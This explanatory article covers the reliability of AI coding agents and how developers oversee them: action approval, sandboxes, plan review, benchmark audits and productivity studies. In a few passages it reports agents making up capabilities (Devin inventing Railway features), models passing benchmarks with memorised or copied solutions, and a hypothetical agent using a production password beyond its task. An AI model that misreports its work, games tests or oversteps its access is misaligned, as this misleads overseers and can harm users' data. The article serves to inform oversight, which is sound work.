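# How reliable early AI coding agents are, and how people should supervise them

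## What is an AI coding agent, and where can a person check its work?

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and changes software with little human input. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. A model by itself can only suggest code, which a programmer then has to paste into the right file and test. A coding agent connects the model to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and collecting the results, so it can work through a software task in many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among the most widely used.

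AI coding agents make mistakes both in the code they write and in what they do to a computer system while writing that code. Anyone who relies on an agent has to decide what to check and when, and the options depend on how the agent works.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. A user types an instruction. The agent program combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a short description of the folder it is working in, then sends this text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. If it replies with a tool call, the agent program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats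 until the model produces a final message, and a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In this design, the model never acts on the computer directly. It sends each request to the agent program, which can ask the user before carrying it out. This allows action approval, in which a person decides whether the agent may take a particular action, such as running a command.

The loop ends when the model produces a closing message, whether or not the job is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in ordinary use the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. A closing message such as "I fixed the bug" therefore needs checking like the rest of the model's output.

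The model may lose earlier instructions during a long job. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, and when a conversation approaches it, the agent program replaces the conversation with a summary. *How Claude Code works*, a page of Anthropic's current manual for the product, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear at this point. A developer who typed "leave the live database alone" two hours ago cannot be sure that the model still has the instruction. The page advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the program loads at the start of every session.

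### One bug, from instruction to release

Suppose a small hotel's booking system rejects any booking that starts on the day another guest leaves the same room. Two stays clash only if each begins before the other ends, but the program tests for "on or before", so the fix takes only a few characters. The system's developer asks an agent to fix the bug.

Her first chance to intervene comes before she types the instruction. She can write the file of standing rules (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex), which can include the command for running the tests and the folders the agent should leave alone. She can also list the commands the agent may run without asking, and start it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so the agent would work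 on a copy of the booking system with invented guests and have no password for the real one.

Next, she can check her instruction. "Fix the failed bookings" could mean repairing the code or repairing the guests' records, and she can rule out the second reading in a few words. She can also ask for a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads the code and proposes a course of action without editing the source files, so she can easily correct a misunderstanding at this stage.

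In the loop, the model then requests a search for the code that compares dates, reads the file, edits the comparison, adds a test and runs all the tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known case, here a same-day arrival, and compares the result with the right answer. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request for the developer's approval, before each file edit and each command. Other modes skip some or nearly all of these prompts. The developer can stop the agent at any time by pressing a key, or type a correction that reaches the model once the current tool calls finish.

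When the final message arrives, she can read the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. She can also rerun the tests herself, ask for another attempt, or restore the files from the snapshots Claude Code takes before it edits them.

If she is satisfied with the diff, she submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before it enters the codebase. Continuous integration (CI) then runs the tests and other checks automatically, and a colleague reviews the code. The reviewer may also be a program. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) reports that Codex reviews almost every pull request inside the company. Someone then merges the change, accepting it into the main version of the code. Guests don't use the new version until release, when the team installs it in production, the live system that serves real users and holds real data. A careful team tries it on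 a staging copy first and keeps the old version ready to restore.

These later checks exist only where a team has set them up. A developer who works alone can let the agent send its changes straight to the main version without a second person reading them.

### Two meanings of "early"

"Early" can describe coding agents that vendors have sold under labels such as "early access" and "research preview". A research preview is a product that users can try while the vendor is still developing it. "Early" can also describe the first generation of agents, from 2024 on, with or without a label.

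In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer" (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*). Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox, and in one demonstration it built and published an interactive website. Customers had to join a waiting list until that December, when Cognition opened Devin to engineering teams, with prices starting at $500 a month (Cognition, 2024, *Devin is now generally available*).

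Claude Code followed on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described it as a "limited research preview" and "an early product", but it could already edit files, run tests and send code to GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code. OpenAI released a version of Codex for the user's own computer in April 2025 and one that runs on OpenAI's servers on 16 May. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) called the server version "still early in its development" and told users to review all its code by hand. During its preview, users could watch the server version work but could not correct it mid-task, so it lacked one of the checkpoints in the booking example.

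Anthropic's *Claude 4* announced the general availability of Claude Code on 22 May 2025, after less than three months in preview. Codex became generally available on 6 October, after less than five months in preview. Over those periods, the model underlying Claude Code changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models, and the one underlying Codex changed from codex-1 to GPT-5-Codex. A test result for "Codex" therefore means little without a date and the name of the model.

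By late 2026, agents do more work between human decisions. In Claude Code, a model can give parts of a job to subagents, which run in separate sessions and return only a summary to the main one. Recent versions also start in a mode where an automatic classifier, rather than the user, vets most actions.

Use of AI coding agents has grown quickly, though survey estimates differ. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026 and 68% used them daily. Claude Code led with 39%, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports much lower use in April, when 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work at all, up from 31% in 2025. The figure was also 59% among its full-stack developers (those who work on both the visible and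 the hidden parts of an application), so the inclusion of executives, students and researchers does not explain the gap. Sampling is a likelier cause. JetBrains, which sells coding tools, weighted its much larger sample to match the world's developers, while Stack Overflow ran a quick poll.

Most of these users keep some control over the agent. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block unapproved system changes.

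### Four forms of oversight

How people supervise an agent is harder to capture in a poll. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all of the developers used agents at least several times a week. The researchers sorted their answers into four forms of oversight, which closely match the stages of the booking example.

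A priori control is what a developer sets up before giving the agent any task, such as permissions, standing instructions and a list of things it must never delete. Everyone interviewed saw the need for it. Some spent a long time on configuration, but one used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings. Another could not change the settings because a different team had installed the agent.

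In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together before the agent starts. The developers drafted plans, questioned them, and sometimes wrote crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. They also cut large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They struggled most with knowing how much to spell out. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a whole project, because the agent made a technical decision in one part and contradicted it hours later in another.

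Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hardly anyone did this, and at most they glanced at the log or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. One developer found that an agent on the wrong track rarely recovered after a correction, so he stopped it, rewrote the instruction and started again.

Participants mentioned post hoc review, the check on finished work, most often. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others wanted something quicker than reading the code, so they treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary. Some trusted the result when the technology was unfamiliar, including one who had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Every correction added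 to the review work because the agent might have changed other parts of the code, so the developer had to read it all again.

The interviewers asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the four forms are so neatly divided, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. The finding on monitoring may be the most outdated. For serious products, these developers mostly handed over small tasks, which one of them put at "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so there was little to monitor. The interviews offer little guidance on monitoring an agent that works for hours.

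Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that supervision has become the main limit on how useful agents are. They define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on an agent's output and the correct verdict, and steerability as how closely the agent's behaviour after an intervention matches what the person wanted. Neither necessarily improves as models solve harder tasks. Agents now succeed at high rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of real bug reports. But their solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions, so reviewers have more to read.

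### The code and the actions

Reviewers usually read the code that an agent produces, but they also need to check its actions, some of which do not appear in the diff. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls make on the machine as well as its final message.

The hotel's agent might confirm its repair by running a script that enters all the rejected bookings again, using a production database password stored on the developer's computer. The diff would show a correct change of a few characters and a sensible test, so any reviewer would approve it, even though dozens of guests would now have bookings they no longer want. It's also possible for every command to be harmless while the new comparison lets two parties book the same room at the same time.

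Code and actions also differ in when they can do harm. Faulty code can't harm a guest until someone merges and releases it, so several people can look at it first. An action takes effect as soon as the tool runs. Claude Code can restore the files it has edited, but Anthropic notes that its snapshots do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. Reviewing an action afterwards, the form of oversight that the 17 developers talked about most, is too late to prevent damage to those systems. Only limits set in advance, or a decision just before the tool runs, can prevent it.

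How much damage an agent can do depends on where it runs. At launch, the server version of Codex worked on a copy of the user's code in an isolated container without internet access, and the user decided afterwards what to take out of the container (OpenAI, 2025). From June 2025, users could turn internet access on. Claude Code in a terminal can run any command its user can. Sandboxes also have gaps. The one Bolin describes for Codex on the user's own computer covers only the built-in tool for running commands, not tools the user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. If a developer connected the hotel's database through MCP, it would be outside the sandbox.

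## Do vendors' claims match independent tests?

How closely a person should check an agent's work depends on how often it is right. The first figures came from the companies that sell agents, which claimed that agents could work on their own, scored well on benchmarks and saved developers a great deal of time. Most of these figures are accurate for what they measured, but they cover less than the companies' claims suggest. Independent tests have usually measured something closer to what users need to know, though many are small and most are now out of date.

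### Autonomy: what Devin could do alone

When Cognition launched Devin as "fully autonomous", Wu wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks that require thousands of decisions, and that it had completed real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website. The only number in the announcement's support for these claims was Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, where it resolved 13.86% of the tasks by itself. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told it which files to edit.

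This was a large step forward, but Devin still failed about six tasks in seven. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), which appeared three days later, is franker than the announcement. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks, with up to 45 minutes for each and no human help. Devin solved 79. Many successful solutions on this benchmark change a single line. In one failure the report describes, Devin had to add an option to every dataset in a project but missed two, so the tests failed.

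The Upwork claim was based on a demonstration video. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, said that Devin had not completed the advertised job and had spent its time fixing errors in its own code. The client who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe how their research company, Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Two of the successes were small new programs. One copied data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets, and Devin wrote it in about an hour with a few minutes of its user's time. The third success was a set of research notes on building a chat bot, with code that was partly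 wrong but useful. All five attempts to change an existing project failed. In one, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

In one task with an inconclusive result, the team asked Devin to install several applications in a way that the hosting service Railway does not support. A human engineer would probably have discovered this and told them, but Devin kept trying for more than a day and made up features that Railway does not have. The team also found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would work, so users would have to check everything Devin does.

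*Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, reports a similar result on 10 tasks in a chat application. Devin succeeded fully at the simplest task and partly at one other, for $212 in usage fees. A researcher and an undergraduate at Stanford also used Devin for a month. Their account, *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, gives no success rate to compare with Answer.AI's, but it sorts the failures by cause, including those from Answer.AI. Devin communicated poorly with the user, lost track of the state of the work, planned badly, or failed to notice the limits of the systems it was working with, as in the Railway attempt.

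These were small, informal tests. Even if Answer.AI's 20 tasks had been a random sample, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The testers also chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. Three of the five failures on existing projects involved nbdev, a programming tool central to how Answer.AI works, so a company with more common tools might have had more success.

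By November 2025, Cognition was claiming less than full autonomy for Devin. Its report *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) recommends Devin for tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. According to the review, Devin can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement, and it usually does worse when the user adds requirements midway. Customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier, according to the same review.

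The fourth and highest figure comes from Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), which gives Devin 74.2% on an internal benchmark. Three months later, outsiders at Answer.AI and Liquid AI began to see it fail most of their tasks. All four figures can be true because they are percentages of different things.

| Figure | Share of what? | What counted as success? | Who chose the tasks? |
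|---|---|---|---|
| 13.86%, March 2024 | 570 issues from open-source projects | All hidden tests passed | Cognition, at random from a public benchmark |
| 74.2%, September 2024 | Tasks in a private benchmark | Automatic checks, some of them by other AI agents | Cognition, based on customers' use |
| 15%, January 2025 | 20 tasks at Answer.AI | The person who wanted the work found it useful | Answer.AI |
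| 67%, November 2025 | Pull requests that Devin opened | A customer merged the pull request | Customers |

The denominator matters most for the merge rate, which counts only tasks that reach a pull request. Suppose a customer gives Devin 100 tasks. It gets stuck on 40 and opens pull requests for the other 60, and the customer merges 40 of those. The merge rate is 67%, but Devin has completed only 40% of the tasks. Cognition does not report how many tasks ended without a pull request, and merge rates that researchers calculate from public GitHub projects leave out the same failures. The merge rate also rises, even if Devin stays the same, when customers learn to stop giving it the kinds of work it does badly.

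The near match between 13.86% and 15% is a coincidence, because Cognition had improved Devin between the two tests and the tasks had little in common. Still, a buyer who took the launch benchmark seriously and ignored the word "autonomous" would have had roughly the right expectations.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Vendors have used SWE-bench scores in many launches since Devin's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark is scored. Each task comes from a problem that a project has already fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests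 in the second group already pass on the old code and fail if the patch breaks something they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

If the hotel's booking bug were a SWE-bench task, the issue would be the complaint about same-day arrivals. The first group of tests would book a room for the day another guest leaves. The second would check, among other things, that the system still refuses two stays that really overlap. If both passed all the tests, a fix of a few characters would earn the same score as a confusing rewrite of the whole booking system, because nobody reads the code.

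The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the best agent could handle four out of five bug reports in a real project.

### Would the project accept the patch?

To check that reading, the nonprofit evaluator METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The March 2026 study covered 95 tasks and five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers, who decide what code enters their projects, worked on GitHub as they normally would. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.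 They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

Reviewers differ in how strict they are, so a rejection does not always mean that the patch is bad. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, because its acceptance rate is half that of the human patches. The automatic test scores need no such adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

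After the adjustment for strict reviewers, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjusted gap is the fairer measure of the models, but the unadjusted one may be more useful for planning a team's workload, because the team still has to deal with the patches that strict reviewers send back.

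Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke something else or did not properly solve the problem, even though they had passed every test. When METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half the test scores, so the objections were not only about minor details.

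METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short.

METR lists several limits of the study. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. The maintainers also had no continuous integration, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by deleting leftover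 debugging files. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so one person's standards could explain part of that difference.

No model in the study is newer than late 2025, and the gap may be smaller for current ones. METR saw some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included. The finding still gives users a reason to read a diff even when all its tests have passed.

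### Flawed tasks push scores in both directions

METR accepted the test results and asked how useful they were to a project. OpenAI has examined the tests and found that many mark correct work as wrong.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't include, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that nobody requested. Flaws like these make a model's score understate its ability.

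The same audit found a problem that inflates scores. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train language models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

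Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In one check, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

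Three of the four kinds of flaw in the audit can cause a good solution to fail: tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out a requirement, and instructions that mislead the model. The fourth is tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI agents found.

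The top score shows that models have been passing broken tasks. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken and 65.9% are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least 14 points on broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. With the lower count of 27.4%, the minimum is about 8 points. Weak tests, lucky guesses or earlier exposure to the answers may explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Cognition had anticipated this in 2024 and deleted all later changes from the project copies that Devin worked on.

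The errors found in the audits could raise a given model's score, lower it or cancel out, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The audits therefore don't show that agents are worse than their scores. Vendors like to advertise leads of two or three points over a competitor's model, but such leads mean very little on a benchmark with this many broken tasks. A rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large for the flaws to explain entirely, although some of it may come from memorised or copied answers.

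### Time saved

Vendors also claim their products save time. The most widely repeated figure is that developers work 55% faster with GitHub Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces it to an experiment in which GitHub's own researchers timed 95 developers writing a small web server. The version of Copilot tested suggested code as the developer typed, so it was not yet an agent. Cognition's figures for Devin are higher still. In one example from its 2025 review, moving a file to a new system took Devin three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for an engineer. But this compares Devin's running time with an engineer's working time, and leaves out the hours people spent writing Devin's instructions and checking the results.

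A better test would use real work and count all the time a person spends on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included work on any changes that reviewers requested.

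Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

These developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to contribute, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models. The measured effect on speed is now out of date, since both the tools and the way people use them have changed a great deal. The error in the developers' own estimates remains more useful. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points on work they had just done themselves, so personal impressions of time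 saved, including those in customer testimonials, deserve little weight.

METR tried to update the figure with a second trial but couldn't. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept certain tasks out of the study because random assignment might require them to work without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out the tasks where AI saves the most time makes it look less useful. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

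Time had also become harder to measure, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it difficult to report how long a task had taken. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

The raw results suggest that AI saved time. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that these estimates of the saving are probably too low, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The claim that AI makes developers 19% slower is therefore out of date, but this trial doesn't provide a reliable number to replace it.

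Developers' answers are much more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two, and judged that both were exaggerating.

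### Evidence from companies

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of faulty self-assessment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used such records from Microsoft, which gave engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI (Copilot for the command line) around the start of 2026. They studied active engineers who were using one of the tools in the week of 5 January, and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it from the output of colleagues who never adopted either tool. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than the estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from older AI tools.

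This is much stronger evidence than a customer testimonial, but engineers decided for themselves whether to adopt the tools. If engineers with a busy spring ahead were more eager to try an agent, they would have opened some of the extra pull requests anyway. The researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect (a change of about -1%), which makes a permanent difference between the groups unlikely. This check can't rule out a difference that arose only after January.

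They also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in their own weeks without the tools, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This does not show that heavier use causes higher output, because a week full of small, easy jobs would produce more pull requests and perhaps more use of the agent as well.

The authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose this. Their affiliation matters most for their comparison of the two products, in which Copilot CLI had about twice the effect of Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. Neither explanation would help another company choose between the two products.

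The study's main weakness is that it measures output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request can be tiny, and splitting one change into three triples the count. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure quality, which they call the pressing open question. The count also doesn't measure whether engineers still understand their own code, which they need to do to supervise an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study in which people built websites either with an agent or mostly by themselves, found that agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

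Two larger studies examined whether writing more code leads to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases of new versions by only 20%.

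The study attributes the shrinking gains to steps that still depend on people. If a ten-day job takes four days of coding and six of review and release, an agent that writes the code instantly still leaves six days of work. The study also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown in most of them, but total use of new apps had not. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

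Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, do cover work inside companies. They compared 718 firms before and after each adopted AI tools, using records of code changes and of the tasks that teams planned and completed. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that with agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The rise in pull requests is close to Microsoft's 24%. But the rate at which firms completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change. A moderate gain could have gone undetected because the data vary so much. Even so, Microsoft's similar rise in pull requests doesn't prove that its teams delivered more features.

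Chen and Stratton trace the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. They expect the delay to shrink if agents start to write code that needs less checking, but their data, which run to March 2026, do not yet show this, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

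## How often does agents' work hold up in real use, and how does it fail?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that fixes a bug on one attempt may fail on the same bug on the next. One success shows that the agent can do the job, but a developer needs to know how often it succeeds before letting it work unsupervised.

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026 whose makers ran each task three times under identical conditions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The tasks were personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, not programming, but the makers ran models in several agent programs, including the coding agent Claude Code. Results also depended on the program. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one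 called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons, which the last section used to compare two ways of grading, can also show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither figure measures how long an agent can work without supervision.

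GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made the horizon about five and a half times shorter. Extrapolating the same curve gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

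A 50% horizon describes an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, and a user usually can't tell in advance which group a task belongs to.

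Horizons have grown quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that they double about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

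METR needed the new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones, which could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Estimates near that limit also depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a modelling mistake, and correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The models did worse on the work in the November update that is harder to score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

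Even in programming, a task that METR counts as 27 hours of work would often take a maintainer much less time, because METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Its tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike much of a maintainer's work.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder partly because the agent has more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step matters, and no error is repaired. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. To complete 80% of its 100-step tasks, the agent would have to make no more than about one error in 450 steps.

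The formula underestimates agents' success because agents repair some of their errors. If an agent fixes nine out of ten errors, its rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Many errors are also harmless, such as opening the wrong file, which takes the agent a few seconds to correct.

To recover from a mistake, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. The hotel's agent would see a failed test if it got the new date comparison wrong. But if it misread "fix the failed bookings" as an instruction to change the guests' records, it would get no such sign, because it would check its work against the same misreading.

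Agents' failures also cluster in particular tasks. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64. METR found that it did so on about one in three. An agent with a good average success rate can therefore still fail almost every time at one kind of work.

### Unaided success at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) shows the same unevenness in the work of its own researchers' agents. It estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

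Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, 35% of those that involved launching the runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A team that knew only the overall rate would check the monitoring too much and the serving code too little.

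Agents often finish a task after a correction, so an unaided success rate of 35% doesn't mean that the other 65% of the work was wasted. In the September edition, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. For that edition, an AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

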